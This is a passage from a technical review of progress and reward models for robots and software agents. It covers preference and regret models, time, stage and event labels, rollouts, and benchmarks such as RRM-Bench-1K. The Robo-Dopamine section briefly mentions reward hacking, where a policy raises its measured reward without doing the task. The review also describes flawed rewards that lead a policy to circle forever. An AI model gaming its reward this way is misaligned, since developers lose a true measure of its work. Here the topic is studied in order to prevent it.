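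Another option is to let the reward depend only on the current state. A state then earns the same reward whenever it is visited, so attempts that visit states in different proportions give separate equations for the same unknown rewards. This works only if the model can see the state. A closed drawer looks the same whether or not the cup is inside, so a reward model that sees only the current image must score both cases alike. Zolnouri and Cayci address this by estimating the probability of each hidden state from the history. Errors in that estimate carry over into the learned reward, and more comparisons do not remove them while the model of the environment stays fixed.

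One could also compare single actions, each in its own state, as Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) do in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*. Such preferences reduce to a single reward per action only if their margins add up. They do in model A, where the lift beats the drop by 0.8, the drop loses to doing nothing by 0.3, and the lift beats doing nothing by 0.5. But someone who judges a robot's position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three, can prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that one can still look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, and that under standard conditions the best such policy needs to consider only the current state. Developers could train a robot this way, but they wouldn't get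 a progress score.

### Do people add up rewards?

The argument so far assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The summed-reward model favours the first clip because that car has lost no reward yet, while the second car has received a small penalty. Most people would presumably choose the second clip.

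They propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If the environment is predictable, the regret of a clip $\tau$ that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is again the total reward to expect under the best policy. This equals minus the sum of the steps' advantages under that policy. Suppose each step costs 1 until a robot reaches its goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people prefer the clip that approaches the goal.

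To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, where they earned money for reaching the destination and lost a large amount for hitting a sheep. Knox and colleagues then collected 1,812 comparisons between clips from 50 people. The regret model predicted these choices better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, while guessing scored 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

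This is decent evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, but the gap is modest and the setting was favourable. The participants had practised the task and knew its rewards, and the researchers removed people who showed poor understanding. The regret model assumes that annotators can recognise good behaviour, which is less likely when they watch an unfamiliar robot. With large training sets, both models also learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving. (The summed-reward model managed this only with an extra batch of comparisons chosen to help it. Without them, its policies did worse than random ones.)

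The regret model also has a theoretical advantage. Given unlimited comparisons of all possible clips, it always recovers a reward with the right set of best policies. The summed-reward model sometimes doesn't, even when people do judge clips by adding up rewards. One reason is the arbitrary zero point, which now applies to each step's reward. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes no prediction about clips of equal length, but in the example above it changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.

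However, the two models make identical predictions about whole attempts that start in the same state of a predictable environment and run until the task ends, because the $V^*$ terms cancel. Switching to regret therefore gives no extra information about what happened in the middle of those attempts.

### When an advantage is used as a reward

The choice does matter with shorter clips. If people judge by regret but developers fit the usual summed-reward model, the model learns each step's advantage under the best policy instead of its reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) analyze what happens when training uses those advantages as rewards.

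If the estimates are perfect, the scores equal the reward from shaping with the ideal potential $V^*$. The best action in each state scores zero, and any other action scores less. The best policy therefore stays the same, and learning is fast.

Estimated advantages are less reliable as a reward, because comparisons don't determine the constant added to every estimate. If the estimates are slightly too high and the robot can earn a positive total by moving in a loop, the best policy under this reward is to circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, the best policy is to end the attempt, which is harmful in tasks where the robot should keep going. Knox and colleagues trained policies in 90 small grid worlds and compared two approaches: using the estimates as a reward, and simply choosing the action with the highest estimate. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the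 sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

Choosing the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action comes first. Developers who want a reward can include clips that continue past the end of an attempt, with zero reward for the extra steps. This moves the best action's score closer to zero, though not all the way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that adding clip pairs that help settle the constant led to near-optimal behaviour more often. It also suggests the link to advantages may explain why the summed-reward model learned useful rewards from people trained to judge by regret.

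So the mistake is often harmless for finding a good policy, but it matters for measuring progress. Dropping an object that a skilled robot could easily pick up again adds little regret but sets completion back a lot. The recorded choice doesn't show which of these standards the person used.

### Testing comparisons between and within attempts

In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether whole-attempt comparisons produce useful step rewards. They first trained a vision-language model to predict progress from elapsed time in successful attempts. They then trained several copies further, each with different supervision, on simulated tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door.

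The first copy received only more time labels. The second also learned to pick the successful attempt when shown one success and one failure at the same task. The third received time labels plus relations within attempts, such as progress being lower after a drop than before it. The second and third copies used the same 2,559 additional attempts, and the researchers matched the amount of visual data they processed.

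The researchers then froze each reward model and used its progress score as a shaping potential while training robot policies on four of the tasks, with five random seeds per task. Their main measure was the area under the learning curve, or the average success rate over training. They also measured how often the score was lower after a robot had permanently lost progress, and how much the score varied within an attempt.

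| Supervision in continued training | Area under learning curve | Final success | Score lower after a loss | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels | 19.6% | 46.1% | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Time labels and whole-attempt preferences | 19.4% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 0.568 |
| Time labels and within-attempt relations | 36.7% | 74.7% | 54.5% | 0.510 |
| Within-attempt relations only | 8.3% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 0.002 |
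| No learned reward, only the reward for success | 14.9% | 27.1% | – | – |

Adding preferences made no difference to learning, while adding relations nearly doubled the area under the curve. After preference training, the model picked the successful attempt in 96% of 433 unseen pairs, and its accuracy averaged 98% on the four tasks used for policy training. But it still gave the policy no better guidance during an attempt.

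The gain is unlikely to have come only from training on attempts with setbacks. In a further control, the researchers kept the same mix of data but switched off the relation loss, and the area under the curve was 19.1%.

The results are noisy. The standard deviation across seeds was 7.8 percentage points for the model with relations and 14.3 for the one with preferences, so the gap between them is about 2.4 standard errors if we treat the seeds as independent. On one task, the final success rate with relations was 52.8% with a standard deviation of 48.6, so some runs mastered the task and others failed almost completely. The researchers also trained only one reward model of each kind, so the spread doesn't include variation from training the reward models. Still, the model with relations had the highest average on all four tasks.

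The experiment is also an imperfect test of the argument about totals. The preference judgement came from a separate output of the network, which read both attempts together and didn't have to equal a sum of step scores. Preference training could therefore improve the progress score only through the parameters that the two outputs shared. The share of correctly lower scores after a loss rose from 41.6% to 48.6%, but this wasn't enough to speed up learning. The relations also contained more information than the preferences, because annotators had marked when each setback happened, while the preferences used only the final outcome. The experiment supports collecting that extra information, but it doesn't show that preferences are a less efficient way to use the same labels.

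### Why relations need a scale

The model trained further on relations alone had the highest share of correct orderings but the worst learning curve. Its scores varied by an average of only 0.0021 within an attempt, so they often showed the direction of a change correctly but showed almost nothing about its size. In one failed attempt, its scores all lay between 0.0013 and 0.0036, yet 15 of 16 were correctly lower than the score before the loss. The model trained only on time labels got 2 of those 16 right, and the model trained on both got 14.

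A robot's score should stay about the same when it stalls, and it shouldn't rise when the robot makes no further progress. A constant score easily satisfies both of these relations and many others. But a score that varies by only 0.002 adds almost nothing to a task reward of 1 when it is used as a potential for reward shaping.

Multiplying the output by 500 wouldn't solve this, because it would also magnify errors, and the relations don't specify how large any change should be. Time labels provide a scale by setting the start of a successful attempt to 0 and the end to 1. They are wrong during stalls and setbacks, where the relations correct them. Combining the two improved learning, but the combination still ordered only 54.5% of the tested moments correctly, so it is far from a reliable detector of lost progress.

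### The case for comparing whole attempts

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, view whole-attempt comparisons more favourably. They point out that robotics laboratories have many failed attempts, but nobody knows what progress value to assign to each frame of a failure. Comparing two attempts doesn't require those values. Their model, Robometer, learns progress from time labels on successful demonstrations, and learns from failures by predicting which of two attempts went better. They trained it on more than a million attempts by 21 types of robot, along with videos of people.

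The main measure was Kendall's tau, which here compares the model's final scores with the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts. It is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for a random order. On LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks that the models had not trained on, time labels alone gave a tau of 0.63. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.74, although the training data still contained no failures. Adding 1,929 failed attempts raised it to 0.92. On real attempts from new scenes, including some with robots absent from the training data, the same additions raised tau from 0.31 to 0.54 and then to 0.64. The average gap between the final scores of successes and failures quadrupled on both sets.

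These improvements are large, but they are in something quite close to what the comparisons teach. A model can put final scores in the right order and still be wrong about every frame before the last. To check that the gains carried over, the researchers trained policies on two LIBERO-90 tasks with five seeds each. Policies learned fastest with the full model, needing a quarter to half as much experience as with a reward for success alone. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the success reward eventually works nearly every time, so the test measures learning speed. The *Event2Reward* tasks were harder, and many runs with the success reward alone had failed by the end.

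The comparisons also differed. Every pair in *Event2Reward* consisted of a success and a failure, while Robometer's training included demonstrations played partly in reverse as well, so that a robot appears to undo its work. Robometer learns to prefer the normal version, and it also receives progress labels that fall during the reversed part. These labels give it some of the within-attempt information that the preference-trained copy in *Event2Reward* lacked, which may be why its score falls sharply in an example where a robot drops a marker.

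On real robots, training with Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes. Training with an older reward model, RoboReward, reached 55%. This is good evidence for the whole system but weaker evidence for the comparisons, because the two models also differ in their training data and in the form of their scores.

Nie and colleagues later tested Robometer on 40 LIBERO tasks after adapting it to each of four task sets with 200 attempts. Adding Robometer's step rewards to the success reward raised final success from 47.4% to 60.6% on one set and from 26.8% to 40.9% on another. On a third, results with and without them were about level, at 34.0% and 36.8%. On the last, adding them lowered success from 66.4% to 56.4%. Event2Reward did best on all four sets, but its developers ran the comparison, and it had a newer underlying model and different pretraining.

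How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. In their survey of robot reward models, Liang and colleagues tested 27 systems and found that the best final scores rank whole attempts well enough to choose between them or filter training data. RoboReward filtered finished attempts well but was the worst of all at detecting lost progress.

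## How can a model be taught to score progress?

A record of which attempts succeeded does not measure progress within each attempt, so a progress model needs labels for the intermediate states or steps. Developers derive these labels from something observable, such as elapsed time, and the model learns any errors this substitute introduces. All the models in this section output a number with no written reasoning.

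### Elapsed time

The cheapest label is the share of time that has passed in a successful demonstration:

$$y_t = \frac{t-t_0}{T-t_0}$$

where $t_0$ is the moment the task starts and $T$ is the moment it is complete. This needs no annotation beyond the start and end, but it assumes that progress rises at a constant speed. If the demonstrator spends 5 of 20 seconds fumbling for the cup, the labels rise by 0.25 while nothing changes, and the model learns that fumbling is progress. A drop in a demonstration that ends well gets rising labels too. A failed attempt gets no labels at all, because it has no moment of completion to serve as $T$.

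Differences in pace add more noise. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SARM* that flattening a T-shirt takes more movements when the shirt starts in an awkward position, so equally flat shirts can receive progress labels from 0.2 to 0.8. A model that minimises squared error then learns an average of those labels.

The network may also learn to predict progress from a frame's position in the video instead of its content. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore marks the position of the first frame only. The model needs the direction of time to distinguish, for example, pulling from pushing, but numbering every frame would let it predict the label without the images. *ReWiND* also pairs videos with the wrong instruction and sets those labels to zero, so that the score depends on the task and not just on how purposeful the motion looks.

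### Reversed and repeated frames

A video of a robot picking up a cup, played backwards, looks like a robot losing its grip. ReWiND uses this to create setbacks with known labels. It keeps a demonstration up to a randomly chosen frame $i$, then appends the preceding $k$ frames in reverse order. Cutting a 100-frame demonstration at frame 60 and playing 20 frames backwards gives labels that rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also repeats frames to imitate stalls, so its training data includes level labels as well as rising and falling ones.

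Some evidence suggests that training on reversed clips helps. Chen and colleagues trained one version of their model with reversed clips and one without, then used both to classify 36 real attempts as successes, partial successes or failures. The version trained with reversed clips classified 35 correctly, compared with 30 for the other. The two versions had almost the same error on held-out demonstrations, so a test on successful attempts alone would not have shown the difference.

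But reversed videos imitate many accidents poorly. A cup that slips falls faster than the arm lifted it, and it may roll or land on its side. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some reversed sequences are physically implausible, but argue that these should do no harm because the robot will never produce them. The more serious problem is that, as Nie and colleagues point out, editing demonstrations cannot create failure states that the demonstrations never reached. Repeated frames have a similar gap. They show no motion, while a stalled robot usually keeps moving, so a model trained on them could learn that any motion is progress.

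### Signed changes between two states

Another option is to show the model two states and train it to output how much the second advances the task. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a model, VLAC, on pairs of frames from more than 4,000 hours of human and robot video. If the first frame comes at time $i$ and the second comes $\Delta t$ later, the label is

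$$c = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

which is the share of the remaining time that passes between them. For frames at 20 and 60 seconds of a 100-second demonstration, this gives 40/80 = 0.5. Reversing the order of the frames makes the label negative. If the pixels of two frames differ by less than 1%, the label is zero. This removes idle periods, but it may also erase small, decisive movements, such as the last millimetre of an insertion.

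To recover total progress $v$, one chains the outputs:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + c\,(1-v_t)$$

Each comparison therefore multiplies the remaining distance, $1-v$, by $1-c$, so errors compound. Suppose the robot stalls at 0.5 and the model outputs 0.02 instead of 0 in each of 50 comparisons. The remaining distance shrinks by a factor of $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, and the estimate rises to 0.82. Adding plain differences with the same error would give 1.5, above the maximum of 1. Chaining keeps the estimate below 1, but it is still far above the true value of 0.5.

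The model in *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) outputs a "hop", which is the change in progress divided by the distance still to go if the change is forward, or by the distance already covered if it is backward. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 is a hop of −0.7/0.9 ≈ −0.78. The VLAC formula as written would give −0.7/0.1 = −7 for the same fall, because only 0.1 of the time remained.

To limit drift, Tan and colleagues average three estimates: the chained total, a direct comparison with the starting state, and a direct comparison with the goal state. The direct comparisons do not accumulate errors, while the chained total captures small changes better. The two direct estimates tend to diverge in situations unlike the training data, so an optional check leaves the progress score almost unchanged when they disagree strongly. This check is intended to prevent reward hacking, where a policy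 raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

In training on real robots, VLAC raised the success rate on four tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, and Robo-Dopamine raised a policy's success rate from near zero to 95% in about 150. The tasks differed, so these figures don't show which kind of label is better. Both systems still need an underlying scale for progress. VLAC bases it on elapsed time, while Robo-Dopamine uses keyframes that people mark in each demonstration and counts every segment between keyframes equally.

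### Annotated stages

Stage labels limit the clock's errors by correcting the score at each milestone. For *SARM*, annotators marked where each subtask began and ended. Chen and colleagues then calculated the average share of time that each subtask took across the dataset, $\bar\alpha_k$. A frame that lies a fraction $\tau$ of the way through subtask $k$ gets the label

$$y = \bar\alpha_1 + \dots + \bar\alpha_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k\,\tau$$

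If flattening comes first and takes half the total time on average, a shirt that has just been flattened gets a progress score of 0.5, whether flattening it took ten seconds or a minute.

Within a subtask, the label still rises with time, so fumbling during the flattening earns credit. The shares reflect how long the subtasks usually take rather than how hard they are. The formula also assumes that every attempt goes through the same subtasks in the same order. Chen and colleagues discarded demonstrations that lacked the full sequence or contained serious mistakes, so setbacks entered the training data only through reversed clips.

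They used the score to weight a mixed set of demonstrations, so that the policy learned more from actions the model associated with rising progress. The resulting policy folded a crumpled T-shirt in 67% of attempts, while one that imitated all the data equally never succeeded. When the shirt started flat, the success rates were 83% and 8%. This is a large improvement, but it is a less demanding test of the score than reinforcement learning, because the policy was not trained by trial and error to raise the score and so had no opportunity to exploit its errors.

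The main drawback is that each new task needs its own list of stages and its own annotation. *SARM2* (2026) tries to avoid this by replacing task-specific stages with 22 classes of basic action that many tasks share.

### Events turned into constraints

Real failures contain the setbacks that demonstrations lack, but their exact progress is hard to score. After a cup falls onto the table, for example, it is much easier to say that progress has decreased than to say whether it is now 0.1 or 0.3. Event2Reward, whose within-attempt relations outperformed whole-attempt preferences in the previous section's experiment, learns from such comparisons.

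Annotators mark four types of event. In the penalties below, $p_t$ is the model's score at a moment during an event, $\bar p_a$ is its score at a reference moment before the event, $\bar p_r$ is its score after a recovery, and $[z]_+$ is the larger of $z$ and zero.

| Event | Relation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Progress stays about level | $[\lvert p_t-\bar p_a\rvert-0.02]_+^2$ |
| Setback and recovery | Progress is lower than before the loss and after the recovery | $[p_t-\min(\bar p_a,\bar p_r)+m_e]_+^2$ |
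| No further progress | Progress never rises above the reference | $[p_t-\bar p_a]_+^2$ |
| Setback without recovery | Progress stays lower than before the loss | $[p_t-\bar p_a+0.1]_+^2$ |

The margin $m_e$ is normally 0.1 but shrinks when the reference scores are close to zero. Training treats the reference scores as constants, so after a drop, training lowers the later score instead of raising the earlier one.

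Suppose the model scores the cup at 0.50 before a permanent drop and 0.45 after it. The penalty is $(0.45-0.50+0.10)^2 = 0.0025$, and it disappears once the later score falls to 0.40. If true progress is 0.2, the loss doesn't push the score down any further. The 0.1 is a training setting rather than a measurement, so the model learns to subtract at least that much for a trivial slip and may subtract no more for a disaster. The overall scale comes from ordinary time labels on successful attempts without events.

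Nie and colleagues started from about 100,000 recorded attempts by real robots and kept 72,592, nearly two-thirds of them failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can read images, first searched each recording for events and then used denser frames to refine their timing. People also annotated every retained attempt without seeing the model's labels. The annotation rules required evidence that the state of the task had changed. For example, a missed grasp counted as a setback only if the robot had already been holding the object.

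In one source of 8,146 attempts, the machine and human annotators agreed on the main type of event 87.6% of the time. Reviewers examined 1,370 attempts with conflicting or incomplete labels. They sided with the human 1,079 times and with the machine 230 times, so the machine labels alone would have been noticeably worse. Auditors also checked 800 attempts on which the two had agreed, and 3.25% needed correction.

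In the earlier comparison with Robometer on 40 LIBERO tasks, adding Event2Reward's step rewards to the success reward raised final success from 36.8% to 46.9%, 47.4% to 72.2%, 66.4% to 76.3% and 26.8% to 54.6% on the four task sets. On real robots, the researchers compared policies after 30 minutes of training:

| Reward | Three precise insertion tasks | Three object manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
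| Success only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Each real-robot result averages three training runs per task, so the insertion gap is fairly convincing and the manipulation gap less so.

The large annotated dataset accounts for little of the improvement. On the LIBERO set where Event2Reward reached 72.2%, a version that skipped training on this dataset reached 70.1%. Both versions learned from about 20,000 hours of human and robot video, and both received event labels on attempts at the target tasks. Labels on target-task attempts take little work. For each real-robot task, Event2Reward used five successful attempts and five flawed ones, and marking the events in the flawed ones took about a minute.

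### Comparing observations with a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, can compare individual moments without event annotations. An earlier system, RL-VLM-F, gives the model two camera images and a description of the task, prompts it to pick the image that shows better progress, and fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the answers. Because the images can come from any point in any attempt, these comparisons constrain scores in the middle of an attempt, unlike comparisons of completed attempts.

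Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, ask for a ranking of three, four or five images instead. They fit the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item:

$$P(o_1 \succ \dots \succ o_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(o_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(o_j)}}$$

where $r(o_k)$ is the score of the image ranked $k$-th. With three images scoring 2, 1 and 0, the top one comes first with probability 0.67 and the middle one then beats the last with probability 0.73, so this ranking has a probability of 0.49. For two images, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. One query that ranks five images implies ten pairwise comparisons, which makes the labels cheaper.

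As with other scores fitted to comparisons, the zero point is arbitrary, and the gaps between scores reflect how consistently the labelling model prefers one image to another, not how much more progress that image shows. A single image also doesn't show what happened earlier in the attempt, and the reward model learns any labelling mistakes that result.

In three simulated manipulation tasks, Katkuri and colleagues' best ranking configuration reached a mean final success rate of 86%. On each task, at least one list length matched or beat the pairwise methods, but this is a weak test because there were three list lengths to choose from. In two of the three tasks, the best preference-based method learned from rankings, either directly or split into pairs. Rankings therefore look like an easier way to collect comparisons, but not yet a clearly better one.

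### Continuing from the same step

Language models solving text problems allow a more direct measurement, because one can return to any step and try again. *Math-Shepherd* automated this for mathematics, as *Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes, by building step labels without human annotators. A policy continues a partial solution $N$ times, and the label is the share of these continuations, or rollouts, that reach the correct answer:

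$$\hat Q = \frac{\text{number of correct continuations}}{N}$$

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses labels of this kind as a baseline. These labels are noisy estimates of value under the policy that writes the continuations. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.18. If a step raises success from 50% to 60%, estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 continuations before the step and 200 after it. A reward model trained on many such labels averages out some of this noise.

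*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) applied the idea to agents, using a fixed policy to produce the continuations. This is difficult because an agent changes its surroundings, so the earlier state must be restored before another continuation can start from it. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) require that any fixed sequence of a given number of further actions have the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. Software projects can often meet this condition, because a developer can save the files and the running environment.

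Li and colleagues select up to four decisions in each attempt, restore the state before each one, and let the policy continue from a different action. The original action's advantage is the original attempt's final reward minus the new attempt's. This method doesn't require training a reward model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 41.7% of problems, compared with 36.7% when trained with outcome rewards for the same time on the same hardware. However, the researchers trained only on tasks that passed a filter for repeatable results.

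To resume an agent from saved files, its context must match them. *SPROUT* (2026) resumes agents only between turns, because within a turn the agent has already committed to a series of tool calls. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering interrupted training, saves the agent's context together with its files and running processes, but its guarantee doesn't cover changes to remote services.

Irreversible actions therefore rule out this kind of label. If an agent cancels a customer's booking, a second continuation from the step before would start with the booking already cancelled, and restoring the agent's files would not undo the cancellation. Developers can use a simulated booking system instead, but the labels then depend on how closely the simulation matches the real system.

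If the environment can't be restored to an earlier state, each step has only one observed continuation. Its final result is an unbiased sample of the action's value under that policy, but it is a single 0 or 1 and doesn't show how the action compares with others in the same state. A model trained on many attempts can estimate how the actions compare. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) uses a learned value model to score several possible actions and carries out only the one with the highest score. Annotators can also judge steps directly. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) distinguishes steps that advance the task, steps with little effect, and steps that are wrong or counterproductive. These labels give the direction of each change but not its size.

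### Combining the sources

A useful progress score needs a scale and must change in the right direction at each moment. If one model scores many tasks, a given score must also mean the same thing on each task.

| Source of labels | Scale | Direction of local change | Comparability across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Yes, from 0 to 1 | Wrong during stalls and setbacks | Only at the start and end |
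| Reversed or repeated frames | Yes, taken from time labels | Right for setbacks that resemble reversed demonstrations | Only at the start and end |
| Signed changes | Yes, but totals drift | As good as the labels behind them | Only at the start and end |
| Annotated stages | Yes, with fixed milestones | Right between stages, unreliable within them | Start and end, plus any shared stages |
| Events | No | Yes, where annotators marked an event | No |
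| Comparisons of observations | No | Yes, where the images show the change | No, unless comparisons link the tasks |
| Rollouts | Yes, as a chance of success | Yes on average, for the policy that continues | Yes, as a chance of success under that policy |

Time labels combined with events cover the first two columns and make tasks comparable at the start and end. But a score of 0.5 still means that half the usual time has passed, which could be the easy half of one task and the hard half of another. Stages combined with events would make scores more comparable if annotators used the same stages for different tasks. Rollouts alone cover all three columns wherever developers can restore the state, but they measure a policy's chance of success rather than how much of the task is complete, so the labels go out of date as the policy improves.

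The third column is necessary when a developer keeps every demonstration that scores above 0.8 across hundreds of tasks. A robot learning a single task with potential-based shaping doesn't need it, because shaping compares states within one attempt.

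## Do progress models follow the task or the clock?

Most progress labels come at least partly from elapsed time, so a model trained on them may learn to track time and little else. The usual test doesn't detect this because it measures how well the model's scores correlate with frame order in videos of successful attempts. A model that output the fraction of time elapsed, without using the images, would score a perfect 1.

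*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) points out that the test can even penalise a correct model, because progress should fall when the robot makes a mistake. In the cup example, the correct scores of 0, 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0 have a rank correlation with time of 0.8, while a clock gets 1.0. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) avoids this by computing the correlation on clean successes only, but that also removes the moments when a clock would be wrong.

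*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) plays each successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous clip. A model's score should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and the test result is the average of the two halves' correlations with this expected pattern. A model that tracks only elapsed time gets +1 and −1, which average to zero. TOPReward, which uses a vision-language model's probability that the task is complete, scored 0.94 on frame order with its larger model but 0.25 on this test. On the same two measures, Robometer scored 0.86 and 0.89, and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.99 and 0.96.

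A model can pass the reversal test by judging each image in isolation, so Liu and colleagues also tested long tasks in which the scene looks similar again after more of the work is done. On these tasks, Robometer's correlation with frame order fell to 0.02, while TOPReward's was 0.91, as one would expect if it tracked elapsed time. GPT-6.1 Sol did well on both tests, but it got every required rise and fall in progress right in only 33% of attempts that contained an error, whether the robot ignored the error, fixed it or failed to fix it.

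### Why a better policy doesn't settle it

A policy can improve when trained with a flawed progress score, so its improvement does not show that the score follows the task. In the *Event2Reward* experiment, the progress model that was trained further on time labels alone improved the policy, although it missed most permanent losses. Rewarding the passage of time is useful when most of the policy's movements advance the task, and the separate reward for success can correct some of the score's errors.

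The result also depends on the learning algorithm, the starting policy and the choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that, conversely, an accurate progress model may be unsuitable for controlling a robot. To find out whether a model tracks progress or time, one has to test it on attempts in which the two diverge.

### RRM-Bench-1K

Liang and colleagues built such a test, RRM-Bench-1K, as part of their survey of robot reward models. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with up to three cameras per attempt. Learned policies controlled the robots, so nobody staged the failures. Annotators marked every completion, failed attempt and reversal, and fixed rules turned these marks into a reference score that falls when the robot loses progress it had made.

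Four sets of videos, called contrast suites, separate progress from cues that usually accompany it:

- *Motion without effect:* a robot goes through the motion of watering a plant, but doesn't water it.
- *Broken constraint:* a robot places a product in the wrong basket.
- *Achievement later lost:* a robot shelves a book and then knocks the shelf over.
- *Decisive view missing:* a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, but the wrist camera shows only the front of the drawer.

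The 27 evaluators were 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and one model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. The general-purpose models either compared two images taken a second apart or scored every image in a video at once.

The main test measured whether each model's score moved in the right direction from one second to the next. Progress changed 17,381 times but fell only 1,702 times (9.8%). The last column of the table covers 34 failed attempts from the first two suites. It gives the share whose final score was at least as high as that of a typical completed attempt at the same task.

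| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real | Failures scored like successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clock | 1.00 | 0% | – | 100% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 47% | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.90 | 24% | 74% | 6% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 26% | 18% | 9% |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 4% | 21% | – |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 27% | 28% | 50% |
| TOPReward | 0.38 | 50% | 11% | 56% |

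No model detected falls reliably. RoboReward gives one of five grades, which is too coarse to show most changes, and its output stayed the same 73% of the time. Most specialised models instead gave too many false alarms, and the median one predicted a fall in 25% of the seconds when the task was advancing. TOPReward detected half of the falls, but its alarms were barely more accurate than random ones. The general-purpose models that scored whole videos gave few false alarms but missed at least three-quarters of the falls.

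A model that always answered "rising" would score higher than half of the 18 specialised models tested on single camera views. The score is macro-F1, which combines missed changes and false alarms and weights rises and falls equally.

The models detected some falls more easily than others. About half came at the end of a failed attempt at part of the task, and another 41% followed a dropped object or a failed release. Only 66, from seven attempts, came after the robot lost something it had already achieved. Nearly all the models, including 15 of the 18 specialised ones, did better on these 66 than their general tendency to predict falls would explain. An 8-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 68% of them, Robometer 55%, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. The paper plots the scores of nine models for the attempt in which the robot knocked over the bookshelf. When this happened,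 five models' scores fell to almost zero, and two ended higher than before.

Robometer scores only 26% on falls in general but does well on reversed videos. Its training included reversed demonstrations, so the gap supports the concern that a video played backwards is a poor substitute for a real accident.

The suite of broken constraints was the hardest. The general-purpose models detected dropped objects far more often than chance, but they hardly responded when the robot put an object in the wrong place. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction.

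Liang and colleagues examined 131 attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores correlated more strongly with time than with the reference in most of these attempts. This happened in 75% of the attempts for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. However, the typical difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every model. Most models' scores therefore follow time only slightly more closely than they follow the reference. Random fluctuation and insensitivity to change account for many of the models' errors.

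### Final scores are better than moment-by-moment scores

The same models are much better at judging finished attempts. On 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 75% for Flora-Rewarder and 44% for a random choice. The 10% of attempts to which Robometer gave the highest final scores were all fully complete, as were 93% of RoboReward's top 10%. In a random selection, 47% would have been fully complete.

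VLAC-Cut had the best balance between detected falls and false alarms of any specialised model using one camera, but it gave half of the failures in the table a score typical of success. RoboReward has the opposite profile, filtering well but missing nearly every setback. A single ranking of reward models would hide this difference.

### When the camera doesn't show the result

Hiding the decisive evidence lowered macro-F1 for 24 of the 26 evaluators that could be tested with one camera. In the drawer example, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same successful attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera.

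In 22 videos where the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress in 55–99% of the comparisons between two images. The instructions forced them to choose between "closer" and "further", so this shows a bias towards progress more than an inability to notice missing evidence. When they scored whole videos, their scores stayed almost constant. This was reasonable, but the test counted it as an error because the task was advancing out of view. None of the 27 evaluators, as tested, had a way to report that there was too little evidence to judge.

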